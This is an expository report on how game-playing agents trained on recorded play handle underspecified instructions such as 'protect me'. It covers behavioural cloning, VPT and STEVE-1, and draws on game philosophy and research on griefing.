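# Context-dependent intent and underspecified goals in game-playing agents

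## Agents trained on recorded play, and how they are given goals

An embodied agent is a program that perceives a 3D world and acts in it through a body, such as an avatar in a video game. Researchers have trained many such agents on recordings of people playing, and some newer ones take instructions in ordinary language, such as "go to the campfire" or "chop down a tree". But a short instruction is seldom enough to determine what a player wants, because that also depends on what is happening in the game.

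Suppose a player types "protect me" to the agent beside her as a figure comes over a hill. If the figure is a monster, the agent should attack it or at least stand in its way. If it is a friend who has agreed to a duel, attacking would spoil the duel, and she wants nobody else to interfere. If it is a trader she has been waiting for, attacking would lose her the goods and perhaps the trader as well, so the agent should stay close and keep watch. The instruction is the same in all three cases, and the friend and the trader may even look alike on the screen, since both could appear as an armed human walking towards her.

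### What the agent sees and what it puts out

Many of these agents know only what a human player could see about the character they control. The agent in *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) receives a stream of video frames, along with earlier instructions and its own earlier replies, and outputs short sequences of key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. It gets no privileged information from the game. The agent in *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same interface to play Minecraft, an open-world game of gathering, crafting and building. Twenty times a second, it picks an action based on the first-person view and a line of text that names the current subtask. *Game-TARS* (2025) explains that keyboard and mouse controls are attractive because they work across games, whereas older agents had a set of actions made for one title.

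Even the meaning of a mouse movement depends on context. Tang and colleagues point out that the same movement turns the camera when the player is walking about and moves the cursor when a menu is open. A single set of symbols for both uses would be ambiguous, so they gave their model a separate set for each situation.

Other agents work through the game's internals. *GTAGym* (2026) describes OctoGTA, which uses scripts inside Grand Theft Auto V that expose the entities in the scene. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) let four general-purpose agents control their avatars by writing code, and gave them the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and killed it after a little over 27 hours and 605 deaths. That goal is hard to misunderstand because the dragon is either dead or alive. Access to the internals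 would also help with "protect me", but only partly. The agent could learn from the game's labels that the figure is a human player and not a monster, but not whether the fight is a duel.

### Play data and behavioural cloning

Play data are recordings of what people saw and did while playing freely, usually with no record of what they were trying to do. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) describes such data for robotics. A person operating a robot arm looks at the scene, pictures a state she would like to reach, thinks of ways to get there, picks one and carries it out. If a ball is lying next to a cup, she might picture the ball in the cup and then place, toss or bounce it in. Her play is deliberate, but the log holds only the camera images, the robot's joint positions and her commands. It does not include the state she had in mind or the alternatives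 she passed over.

Play data are easy to collect because nobody has to cut the recording into tasks, label it or reset the scene between attempts. They are also varied. On a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door and some buttons, Lynch and colleagues found that play covered 4.2 times as much of the space of possible interactions as expert demonstrations of 18 set tasks recorded over the same length of time. The drawback is that the recordings come without a stated purpose. Game researchers face the same problem, as *3A-VLA* (2026), a paper on agents in 3D game worlds, notes that standard datasets of recorded behaviour lack intent labels.

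Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to turn recordings into a policy, which is the function that maps what the agent has observed, and any instruction, to its next action. For each recorded moment the model looks at the frames so far and gives every possible action a probability. Training then adjusts the model so that the action the person took becomes more probable. In symbols, it minimises

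−Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where π is the policy, aₜ is the recorded action at time t and o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to that time.

The best score under this objective goes to a model that matches the frequencies with which people acted in situations that look the same. Say (the numbers are invented) that when an armed stranger approached, the recorded players attacked six times in ten, backed off three times and walked up to trade once. An ideal clone will attack with probability 0.6. Those frequencies blend players who wanted different things:

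π(a | o) = Σ p(g | o) · p(a | o, g)

Here o is everything observed so far, g is the player's goal, and the sum runs over all possible g. Since the recording leaves g out, the model learns the sum. It behaves like a player drawn at random from all those who were in a similar situation. The history narrows the possible goals a little, because a player who has just laid out goods for sale is probably not about to attack.

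Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, show the blend in a setting where outcomes are easy to count. In Bleeding Edge, a team combat game, players start on a small island and leave it by one of three jump pads, which launch them to different parts of the map. Players have reason to vary their choice with the position of the other team. The researchers cloned 9,875 hours of human play and ran the resulting policy 1,000 times. It reached a pad in 56% of runs and used all three, favouring the middle one as the human players did. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to differences between the recordings and the test conditions. They wanted an agent that always took one particular pad, but cloning alone gave them no way to specify this. A clone also copies unwanted behaviour, since the recordings include novices and malicious players.

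### Video PreTraining

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) applied cloning to Minecraft on a large scale. The web has a vast amount of Minecraft video, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. The researchers therefore paid people to play while software logged their keys and mouse, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a labelling model, which works out what the player did at each moment from the frames before and after it. The model got 90.6% of key presses right on play it had not seen in training. The researchers then ran it on about 70,000 hours of web video and cloned the labelled play.

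The labelling model learned from about a hundred times less data than cloning did. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the labelling model having to learn only the game's mechanics, which are fairly simple. A clone is given only the past, so it must infer what the player intends, and people do many different things in Minecraft.

VPT also discarded most of the roughly 270,000 hours of video its searches found. It kept clean footage of survival mode, where players start with nothing and must gather or craft everything they use. A game mode, in the broad sense of the rules and shared expectations in force, changes what counts as sensible behaviour. VPT dealt with this by leaving the other modes out of the data, so the policy never had to learn to tell them apart.

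Left in a new world for an hour, the policy felled trees, swam, hunted animals, fought zombies at night, ate berries, made dye from flowers and looked through chests in villages. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the hired players made 5.44. This gap is hard to interpret because an agent may fail to make a table through lack of skill or because it is doing something else. When the researchers trained the policy further on recordings of people building houses, it made 213 times as many tables. This suggests that lack of direction explained much of the gap, though the new recordings must also have taught the policy some skill. The researchers acknowledge the limitation, writing that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks."

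### Asking for one behaviour

One remedy is to retrain the policy for each behaviour. Baker and colleagues did this by rewarding an agent for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent ended up making the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, a task that often takes a skilled human more than twenty minutes. But someone playing alongside an agent cannot wait for it to be retrained each time she changes her mind.

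Another approach is to use only situations where the screen makes clear what to do. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used behaviour cloning to train a policy that takes no instructions on 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. They chose test tasks whose opening view was enough to bring out the right behaviour, and found no gain from showing the model more than one past frame. Relying on the screen seems fair for a boss fight, where there is one obvious thing to do, but it would not be for the trader and the duelling friend.

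The policy therefore needs another input to stand in for the missing g, but the first attempts showed that supplying one is not enough. In a side experiment, Baker and colleagues gave VPT the captions of commentated videos, in which players sometimes announce what they are about to do. Afterwards, the sentence "I'm going to collect seeds" made the agent collect more seeds, and "I'm going to explore" made it travel farther. No sentence got it to hunt or gather flowers. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and the text specified a wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway, as most players would have done. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues had the same problem with a later agent built on VPT, which often ignored its goal and reverted to its earlier behaviour until they strengthened the goal's influence.

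Goals can also be given as videos, pictures or sketches. STEVE-1 also accepts a short example video of what the player wants done. A picture can show the desired end state, as in the work of Lynch and colleagues, who trained their robot by taking random stretches of play and treating the last frame of each as the goal. But a picture does not show how to reach that state. A photograph of a ball in a cup fits placing and tossing equally well, and their system samples one of the plans it has learned, so the person who supplied the picture cannot choose which. *DreamFormer* (2026) still lists this ambiguity as the standing problem of imitation from play. A sketch can indicate things that are awkward to name. The SIMA Team drew a tree and told SIMA 2 to find such an object and interact with it "in an appropriate way", and the agent chopped one down.

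Preference judgements change the agent between games. A person compares two recordings of the agent and picks the better one, and training moves the policy towards that kind of behaviour before the next game starts. The player's actions also provide information. Jelley and colleagues suggest that a game designer can play the part herself and let the agent imitate her. During a game, a companion that sees its player lower her sword gets evidence about the stranger without a typed instruction.

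Much of this method comes from language models. Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, from which it learns to predict the next word and picks up good and bad writing alike. They then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on a smaller, more careful set of examples that pair a request with a suitable answer. In preference training, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Jelley and colleagues liken the bad habits of a cloned agent to the unhelpful or toxic replies of an untuned language model, and Lifshitz and colleagues reasoned that VPT, like language models, probably had general abilities that tuning could bring under control. Game researchers also had a practical reason to use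 preferences, because it is hard to write a formula that scores "let's build a house" or a style of fighting, and much easier to say which of two attempts is better.

Tang and colleagues used this recipe for their 2026 agent. They taught it facts about Minecraft, trained it to imitate recorded actions, and then improved it by reinforcement learning, ranking attempts by the state of the game instead of by human judgment. The comparison with language models is weaker in one respect, because a person writes a language model's prompt, whereas in the version of Jelley and colleagues the prompt is the agent's opening view of the game, with no message from a player.

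### Instruction, goal and intent

An instruction is what the player says or shows, such as the words "protect me". A goal is an outcome for the agent to work towards that is specific enough to check, such as the player's health not falling or no stranger coming within ten paces. Intent is what the player wants to happen, whether or not she has said it. A stated goal is underspecified when several outcomes satisfy it and the player wants only some of them. For example, her health might not fall whether the agent kills the monster or the trader, but she may want only the monster killed.

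VPT went against the instruction by making a stone pickaxe instead of a wooden one, but whether it failed the player depends on her intent. Stone is the better tool, so if she only wanted to start mining, she lost nothing. If she planned to burn the wooden pickaxe as fuel later, as Baker and colleagues saw their reinforcement-trained agent do once it had moved on to iron, she would have been annoyed. VPT made what players usually make next, without taking her intent into account.

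Researchers do not always distinguish intent from goals in the same way. *3A-VLA* reduces the instruction "Find a way to quickly enter the safe zone to escape the hazard zone" to the keywords "waypoint, safezone" and calls them intent. A vision-language model produced such keywords for the training data after the fact. They are closer to a goal in the sense above, and they omit both the urgency and the reason for it. Labels written by people can have a similar weakness. Some of the players who supplied data for SIMA 2 described their own free play after they had finished, and the SIMA Team cautions that such descriptions are not causally tied to what the player intended. For example, the caption "attacks the stranger" may describe an accidental blow.

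## Why the same action can be wanted or unwanted

Even an accurate caption for an attack would leave out whether the player was glad of it. That depends on the situation, on what kind of game she is playing and on what she is after. In symbols, the value of an action to her is

r(s, a; m, g)

where a is the action, s is the state of the game (who is where, how healthy and with what weapons), m is the game mode and g is her goal. The state changes from moment to moment, and much of it shows on the screen. The mode and the goal usually last longer and often don't show at all.

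Research on multi-agent planning uses a similar notation. In *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025), an agent infers from the current context what another agent might intend and derives a separate objective for each possible intent. In this report, the intent belongs to the player the agent is supposed to help.

### Changing one thing at a time

A player is ordinarily pleased when her companion shoots a zombie that is coming for her, but a change in the game's state, its mode or her goal alone can make the same shot unwanted. If she is already fighting the zombie at close quarters, the arrow is as likely to hit her as the zombie. If the mode is a contest in which each player scores her own kills, the companion has taken one of hers. If she has dug a pit and wants to lure the zombie into it alive, the shot wastes that work.

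Whether a player wants her companion to build a wall also depends on the situation. At dusk, with monsters outside, she would welcome a wall across the village gate, unless her friend is still outside. In cooperative survival, it doesn't matter who lays the blocks, but in a building competition, a wall that the companion built could get her entry disqualified. If she was keeping the gap open for a railway, she will have to knock the wall down, however well the companion built it.

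Fleeing can also be wrong, even though it looks cautious. A companion that is nearly dead and carrying the player's best tools should run, but one in full health should not if that leaves her alone with the enemy. Retreating does little harm in survival play but may forfeit a formal duel. A companion that runs is useful bait if she wants to draw raiders away from a village, but it lets them across if she wants to hold a bridge.

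Some games show part of this context on the screen. *The 'White-eyed' Player Culture* (Lin and Sun, 2005) describes the Taiwanese version of the online role-playing game Lineage, where a character turns red after killing an ordinary character. Others can then kill the red character without turning red themselves. An agent that works from screen images could learn that the consequences of an attack depend on the target's colour, but it could not see the player's plan for the pit in the same way.

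If two situations look the same to an agent and come with the same instruction, any policy must either take the same action in both or choose at random with the same odds. When the right action differs between them, the agent will sometimes be wrong, however skilled it is at combat.

### How sure the agent has to be

Suppose an armed opponent approaches and the agent can attack or hold back. In the earlier example, the player was fighting a duel, so the agent had to stay out of it. Here, two pairs are fighting, and the agent is the player's partner. The payoffs below are invented.

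| | Duel | Cooperative play |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | +1 | −5 |
| Hold back | −1 | +1 |

Let p be the probability that this is a duel. The average value of attacking is

p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

and the average value of holding back is

−p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p.

Attacking is better when 6p − 5 > 1 − 2p, which simplifies to p > 0.75. The agent should therefore hold back at p = 0.6, even though a duel is the more likely explanation, because attacking averages −1.4 and holding back averages −0.2.

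The threshold is high because wrongly attacking is worse than wrongly holding back. Attacking a friend in cooperative play scores 6 points less than holding back, while holding back in a duel scores only 2 points less than attacking, so the threshold is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. If the player minded an attack on a friend less, so that the −5 became −1, the threshold would fall to 0.5. The agent therefore needs some idea of both which game she is playing and how much she minds such an attack.

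What does "protect me" contribute? The order could raise p only if players give it more often in duels than in cooperative play. Bayes' rule states this exactly, with the odds of a duel after the order on the left:

P(duel | order) / P(coop | order) = [P(duel) / P(coop)] × [P(order | duel) / P(order | coop)]

A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. If the agent thought the two modes equally likely before the order, players would have to say "protect me" three times as often in duels as in the other mode for the order to justify an attack. If only one such encounter in five is a duel, they would have to say it twelve times as often. The meaning of the words doesn't establish either ratio, since a duellist may want cover from her partner and a survivor may be afraid of a stranger. If players are equally likely to say it in both modes, the last fraction equals 1 and the order does not change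 p.

The agent has to estimate p from other evidence, such as the server's rules, an earlier conversation or a banner on the screen. Without such evidence, it defaults to what was common in its training data, so an agent trained on recordings of duels will be too ready to fight. A reward model that scores clips without knowing the mode has a related problem. At p = 0.75, both actions average −0.5, whereas an agent that knew the mode could always get +1, so asking the player would be worthwhile if the annoyance or delay to her amounted to less than 1.5 points.

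### An exclusion nobody thought of

The player could have said "protect me, but leave the trader alone". She probably didn't because traders never crossed her mind, so leaving them out of the order doesn't mean that an agent obeyed her if it killed one.

An instruction can exclude an action the speaker never thought of, as an example in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) suggests. Someone tells Wittgenstein to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. He leaves the question open, but the natural answer is no. Most people would still think the objection fair, and the speaker is not changing his order after the fact.

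An order to show children a game can exclude dice even if the speaker never thought of them. This may be because the speaker would have ruled out dice if asked, or because people who tell one another to show children a game share a practice that excludes gambling. Wittgenstein's nearby remarks are closer to the second explanation, since he describes how people give examples and intend others to take them in a particular way. The two explanations usually agree, but they can conflict. If her companion asked whether to kill a trader, a newcomer to a server might say yes, not knowing that every other player there treats traders as off limits. The agent would attack if it followed her answer, but not if it followed the practice.

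Writing longer orders would not help much either. Wittgenstein observes that an inexact instruction such as "Stand roughly here" can work perfectly well. A chalk line around the spot would be more precise, but the line has a breadth of its own, and the extra precision may serve no purpose. Tennis has no rule about how high to throw the ball, yet it is still a game with rules. In his view, an explanation only needs to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one that somebody can imagine.

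Different listeners would misunderstand different things. Two friends who have played together for a month can say "protect me" to each other and be understood. An agent may misunderstand the same words if it has learned what swords do but not how people on this server treat traders. The order is equally vague in both cases, but the friends can fill in the details from a shared background that the agent lacks.

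### When winning is the wrong kind of help

Outside games, that background includes a preference for efficiency. Someone who asks a helper to take a box upstairs will rarely mind if the helper finds a quicker way, but in a game the same person may mind the shortcut very much.

The philosopher Bernard Suits built his account of games on this point in *The Grasshopper* (1978). The Marginalian (2026), a literary website, quotes his short definition: "Playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." In the full version, a player pursues what Suits calls a prelusory goal, a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. She accepts these rules because they make the activity possible. Winning, which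 Suits calls the lusory goal, exists only within the game.

An agent that carried a golfer's ball to the hole and dropped it in would achieve the prelusory goal (the ball in the hole), but the golfer would not have won. The Gemini agents that killed Minecraft's Ender Dragon met the goal their researchers had set. If they had killed it in the world of a player who was looking forward to the fight, they would have taken that fight away from her.

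In *Games and the Art of Agency*, C. Thi Nguyen (2019) offers an account of why players accept the obstacles. In achievement play, a person wants the win itself or something that follows from it, such as prize money. In striving play, she temporarily takes on the wish to win because she values the struggle. Nguyen, for example, tries hard to beat his wife at racquetball, but he can imagine turning down free lessons from a professional because they would make him too good and spoil their matches. Refusing the lessons would make no sense if he were playing for the win itself.

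Nguyen also describes "stupid games," which are fun only if the players try to win and most fun when they fail. In Twister, players contort themselves to keep their balance, and the best moment comes when everyone falls over. An agent that helped its player stay upright all evening would do what she was trying to do but remove her reason for playing. In an interview about his later book, *Games: Agency as Art*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), Nguyen discusses these games as proof that striving play is possible.

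g is harder to identify than it first appeared, because a striving player has two goals at once. During the match she wants to win, and she wants that because she wants a good match. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, discussing Nguyen, notes that people often take up one activity for the sake of something else, such as knitting for company or kickboxing for health. Nguyen thinks striving play is distinctive because the temporary goal may conflict with the lasting one. A person may try to crush her friends at a board game in order to have a pleasant evening with them. If the agent watched her play, or asked her in the middle of a turn, the evidence would suggest that she wants to win. Choices that reveal her lasting goal, like refusing the racquetball lessons, happen outside the match, where an in-game companion may never see them.

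Some players want the prize, so an agent should not assume that winning for the player is always unwanted. Nguyen notes that one person can play poker both for the money and for the struggle. He also rejects Suits's claim to have defined all games, since some storytelling games seem to have no obstacles. A player building a castle in a free building mode may be delighted if the agent fetches all her stone by the quickest route, but an hour later she may want to fight a dragon alone.

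### Harassment or part of the game

The discussion so far has covered only one player's wishes. Many 3D games have other players, who may disagree with her and with each other about what the mode allows. Research on grief play, in which some players spoil the game for others, gives the clearest evidence of such disagreement.

Foo and Koivisto's *Defining grief play in MMORPGs* (2004) examined how players and developers of massively multiplayer online role-playing games saw grief play. According to Johansson and Verhagen's *And Justice for All* (2010), Foo and Koivisto defined it as play that disrupts another player's experience, usually on purpose. They sorted it into harassment, imposing one's power on others, scamming, and greed play, in which a player follows the written rules but ignores the spirit of the game for her own benefit. Because the definition depends partly on intention, it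 is hard to apply for an agent that sees only what happens on the screen.

Players disagree about whether it is wrong to trick another player out of her goods, even though such a scam clearly falls within Foo and Koivisto's categories. For *Ludic Ethics*, Sparrow, Gibbs and Arnold interviewed 20 players for an hour each about four short stories of controversial acts. One interviewee thought the scammer in the first story was pursuing an in-game goal and had made something like a fair trade. Another called the scam plain nasty, although she was happy to deceive people in Secret Hitler, a party game about deception.

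In a second story, a rival group attacked the guests at a wedding held inside a game. Some interviewees accepted the attack because the game allowed players to fight, and one said that guests in an arena should expect conflict. Another thought that killing the guests would normally be fine in competitive play but could become wrong if they were deeply invested in the game and had their friendships there. A third thought the planning made it worse. The actions in the game are the same in all these judgements. Sparrow and colleagues interviewed only 20 people, so they cannot show how common each view is, but they show how much each person's judgement depends on things a recording may leave out.

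People also judge an act differently depending on whether they or someone else did it. *Ganking, corpse camping and ninja looting* (2013) reports a survey in which self-described griefers were more likely than others to call such acts part of the game. (In ganking, a group or a very strong player kills a much weaker one.) But both griefers and victims were less inclined to condemn certain acts that earlier research had listed as griefing. Rubin and Camm, in *Deception in video games*, likewise found that griefers mostly felt positive or neutral about what they did, while victims associated it with harassment or displays of power. Lin and Sun interviewed 53 players in Taiwan and found people who ran automated programs to raise their own characters' rankings but condemned others for doing the same. On the forums they followed, almost every time someone called an act griefing, someone else denied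 that it was. They suspect that this confusion is one reason game companies seldom step in.

The mode m therefore involves more than an agent could read from the game's files. Johansson and Verhagen describe a common division of game rules into what the code permits, what the written rules allow and what players consider fair. An agent with access to the code and the terms of service could learn the first two. Fair play is harder to learn because it varies from group to group. The code of the team shooter Counter-Strike doesn't prevent camping, which means hiding in one place to ambush opponents, but Jonas Heide Smith notes that players in casual matches may refuse to tolerate it.

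Setting m to follow the local majority means taking a side. David Myers, who studied the online superhero game City of Heroes, argues that groups of players tend to restrict individual and oppositional play, and that this reduces the game's variety. The function r(s, a; m, g) cannot settle which side is right, because it measures only what the action is worth to the player giving the orders. If she tells her companion to raid the wedding and means it, r is positive, even though the bride would score the same attack quite differently.

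### What an underspecified instruction lacks

The player's words may refer to more than one thing. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of whether robots hold off when they should, includes the instruction "Move the bottle next to the plate" in a scene with two similar bottles. The robot should ask which one. "Protect me" is ambiguous in the same way if the player has left her character asleep in one house while she controls a second character elsewhere. She knows which character she means, so a short question or a pointing gesture will clear it up.

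In other cases the words are clear, but the agent lacks a fact. "Attack the player on the bridge" has only one reading if only one player is on the bridge, but the agent may not know that he is an ally who has come to help. A better grasp of English would not supply this missing context. A player may know the fact, the server may store it, or it may have come up in a conversation before the agent joined.

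An agent can miss such requirements even when its plan has no obvious mistakes. *VagueBench* (2026) tested embodied agents on four categories of vague instruction. With looser spatial or logical constraints, agents still recognised the overall goal but often produced incoherent plans. Without commonsense or contextual information, they made fewer obvious planning errors but were worse at inferring what the task implicitly required.

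Real instructions often combine the two problems. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* also includes "Put it where it belongs", where the robot can't determine which object "it" refers to or where the object should go. The person who gave the instruction can be expected to know both.

Sometimes a player tells her companion to build something nice by the river before she has any picture of it. Lynch and colleagues' robot operators imagined a state and then tried to reach it, but a lot of play is looser than that. Wittgenstein describes people in a field who start several ball games, leave many unfinished and chase one another about in between, and he notes that players sometimes make up or change the rules as they go along. He also says that if someone drew a sharp boundary around his concept of a game, he could not accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one.

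If the agent asks this player whether she wants a tower or a bridge, she may well say "a tower". She makes that choice when asked, so it would be wrong to treat her answer as a report of what she had wanted all along. Before the question, g had no value that settled the matter, so r ranked neither the tower nor the bridge above the other. Assigning a probability to each possible goal, which worked for the duel, would suggest that she already had one of those goals and the agent just didn't know which.

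If a player has no goal yet, what she comes to like may depend on what the agent builds first. A tower on the bank might give her the idea of a castle, while a jetty might make her want a harbour. The agent can still try to predict what she will like when she sees it, and put probabilities on that. But she could end up pleased in either case, and the prediction would look correct even though the agent had helped choose the goal by which she judged it. Marking out a floor with a few blocks, which she can remove in seconds, would leave more of that choice to her than building a finished tower.

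## STEVE-1: turning an instruction into a short video goal

STEVE-1 is a language-conditioned agent for Minecraft that Lifshitz and colleagues built on VPT in 2023. When a player types an instruction such as "chop a tree", the agent first converts it into a numerical description of less than a second of video showing that action. It then picks actions likely to lead to such a scene. Newer agents outperform it. On a benchmark of 20 short Minecraft tasks, the 2026 agent of Tang and colleagues averages 85% and STEVE-1 averages 10%. Researchers still use STEVE-1 as a baseline, and CraftJarvis' *Built-in Models*, the documentation for a Minecraft research toolkit, includes it. Its design is simple enough that we can trace an instruction through it and find the step that leaves out the player's situation.

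### The pipeline

The first component is MineCLIP, a model introduced in *MineDojo* (2022). It turns text and video into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and places a clip close to the sentences that fit it. Its developers trained it on 640,000 YouTube clips, each 16 seconds long and paired with the words spoken over it. MineCLIP reads 16 frames at a time, which in STEVE-1 are consecutive and cover 0.8 seconds of play at 20 frames per second. The simpler of MineCLIP's two versions averages the frames and ignores their order, so it could not distinguish an opening door from a closing one. The other version captures some of the order.

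Lifshitz and colleagues use the embedding of a clip as the agent's goal. Training a policy on such goals requires recordings with goals attached, which play data lack, so they added the goals by hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever the player ended up doing as the goal the player had been pursuing. Starting at the beginning of a recording, their program jumps ahead by a random 15 to 200 steps (at most ten seconds), embeds the clip found there, and assigns that embedding as the goal for every step of the jump. It then repeats the process from that point. If a player crosses a field, fells a tree and swims across a lake, felling the tree might become the goal for the steps across the field, and swimming the goal for the steps that follow. The researchers call this packed hindsight relabelling because one training sequence holds several goals in a row, so the policy also trains on examples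 of switching between them.

They then fine-tuned VPT on the relabelled recordings by behavioural cloning, with the assigned goal embeddings as an extra input. The recordings came to 54 million frames, or about a month of continuous play. About 39 million frames came from players OpenAI had hired to build houses or obtain a diamond pickaxe, and the other 15 million came from VPT agents. During the agents' games, the researchers switched at random between versions of VPT and sometimes spun the agent round, so that the recordings would contain abrupt changes of activity.

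The last component, which Lifshitz and colleagues call the prior, translates text into a clip embedding. They wrote descriptions for 2,000 clips by hand, covering less than half an hour of play, and had a language model write 8,000 more instructions. For each of the 10,000 texts, they used MineCLIP to find the five closest clips in their recordings, which gave them another 50,000 pairs. So little hand labelling was enough because MineCLIP already captures most of the relationship between words and pictures. When the researchers removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" and retrained the prior, the agent still dug holes and collected dirt on request. The computing for the fine-tuning cost about $60.

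The whole agent can be written as a product:

p(τ | y) = p(z | y) · p(τ | z)

Here y is the instruction, z is the clip embedding, and τ is the trajectory, which is everything the agent then sees and does. To follow an instruction, the agent samples one z from the first factor and acts on it.

The second factor does not include the instruction y, so the policy never receives the words, and anything in them that z fails to capture is lost. The translator chooses a clip without receiving the state of the game, which is missing from the first factor. For "protect me", it would draw from the same range of clips whether a monster or a trader was approaching. The policy does receive the screen and can adapt how it carries out the clip, but it cannot switch to a different one. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest giving the translator the agent's current view as one way to make text goals work better.

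### What hindsight labels record

Suppose a player digs straight down and falls into lava. Hindsight relabelling may record the fall as her goal, even though she didn't want to fall. The example still correctly shows how to reach lava, because anyone who wanted to end up there could copy her actions.

VPT agents produced over a quarter of the frames in the data, and those frames don't reflect any player's intent. The program labels them the same way as the players' frames. It also doesn't use the instructions OpenAI gave the hired players. If a player punched a cow for food on the way to building a house, the program would label those seconds as punching a cow.

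A clip goal narrows the blend of players that cloning produces, without removing it:

π(a | o, z) = Σ p(g | o, z) · p(a | o, z, g)

where g is again what the player was after. People whose next few seconds include a sword hitting a human figure are less likely to have been trading, so the clip carries some information about g. But a duellist and a robber can both produce that clip, so the agent still learns a mixture of the two.

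Restraint probably shows up even less in the footage. If a player notices a trader and decides to leave him alone, the footage shows walking, and the program will label it as walking. Plans that take longer than ten seconds, like luring a zombie into a pit, never appear in full. Lifshitz and colleagues tried setting goals up to 15 or 20 seconds ahead, but the agent performed worse because a player's current actions have less to do with a scene that far off.

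### Strengthening the goal with guidance

To stop the policy from falling back on VPT's habits, the researchers used classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that Google DeepMind's first SIMA agent also uses. In training, they left out the goal a tenth of the time, so the same network learned to act both with a goal and without one. In play, the network computes two sets of logits at every step. Logits are scores for the possible actions, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. The agent combines the two sets as follows:

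logits = (1 + λ) · conditional − λ · unconditional

The conditional logits take the goal into account and the unconditional ones do not. The number λ sets how far to amplify the difference between them. Here is an invented case with two actions:

| | Conditional | Unconditional | Guided, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 | 0 | 7 × 1 − 6 × 0 = 7 |
| Walk | 2 | 2 | 7 × 2 − 6 × 2 = 2 |

Without a goal, walking scores 2 higher than attacking, and the agent attacks with probability 0.12. The goal reduces that gap to 1, so at λ = 0 the probability of attacking is 1/(1 + e) = 0.27, and the agent still usually walks. Each unit of λ adds 1 to the score of attacking relative to walking, so the two actions are equally likely at λ = 1. At λ = 6, attacking scores 5 higher than walking and its probability is 0.99.

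*ACG* (2025), a paper on robot policies, gives the same rule in terms of probabilities:

π_guided(a) ∝ π(a | o, z) · [π(a | o, z) / π(a | o)]^λ

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(z | o, a), the probability that the goal clip follows if the agent takes action a. Substituting this gives

π_guided(a) ∝ π(a | o) · p(z | o, a)^(1 + λ)

The first term represents what players usually do in this situation and has a weight of 1. The second represents how well the action serves the goal and has a weight of 7 when λ = 6.

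This suggests that guidance may also weaken the agent's tendency to avoid what players usually avoid, though this is an inference that Lifshitz and colleagues did not test. Suppose recorded players seldom attacked in villages, so that without a goal, walking leads attacking by 4 there instead of 2. If the goal again adds 1 to the score for attacking, the agent without guidance attacks with probability 0.05 in the village and 0.27 outside it. At λ = 6, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99. The players' reluctance is still part of the calculation, but it hardly affects what the agent does.

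The inference has limits. The term p(z | o, a) also depends on the situation, so guidance will not make the agent swing at a figure out of reach. The policy may also have learned to give a goal less weight in villages. And players' habits don't always match what the person giving the instruction wants. Discounting habit helps in cases like the one where VPT kept making stone pickaxes for people who had asked for wooden ones.

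*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) offers some indirect support. It found that guidance could make an agent favour unusual behaviour and perform worse, but that guidance amplified the effect of the agent's observation, whereas STEVE-1's amplifies the effect of the goal. At the best settings, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did without guidance. Performance peaked at λ between 5 and 7 and then fell. These counts don't measure whether the agent also became less careful about where it dug.

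### Results

Lifshitz and colleagues tested STEVE-1 on 11 short tasks that fit into the first two and a half minutes of a game, such as chopping a tree or looking at the sky, and on two that need several steps, building a tower and making wooden planks. They ran each short task ten times in different worlds, giving the goal as text or as a hand-picked video clip. They report that STEVE-1 robustly completed 12 of the 13 tasks.

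With the right text, the agent collected 75 times as much dirt as VPT without a goal, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood, and it travelled 4.3 times as far. Nothing directed VPT to collect dirt, so these ratios reflect steering more than skill. The version of VPT that OpenAI trained on captions is a fairer comparison, because it also takes text. STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times as much dirt as that version and 4.4 times as much wood, in half the playing time.

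The researchers also checked whether each goal clip brought out its own behaviour more than the other clips did. They tested 11 prompts against 11 outcomes, using MineCLIP to measure how close each run came to each outcome. The matching prompt came closest for nine outcomes. The exceptions were digging, which the agent confused with getting dirt, and going underwater, which it confused with swimming. MineCLIP is a doubtful measure here because it also supplied the goals, so the researchers watched the videos and scored them by hand. This time they found three exceptions. In one, the agent broke leaves in nine runs out of ten when the clip showed wood being chopped, but in seven when it showed leaves. The other two, which involved swimming and going underwater, each had a margin of one run.

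The hand-scored matrix also records what the agent did besides the requested task. Given a clip of someone collecting seeds, the agent got seeds in five of ten runs and dug a hole in all ten. Given a clip of someone breaking a flower, it broke one in two runs and went swimming in seven. A player who wanted a few seeds from her garden would care about the holes, but the success rate for seeds doesn't count them.

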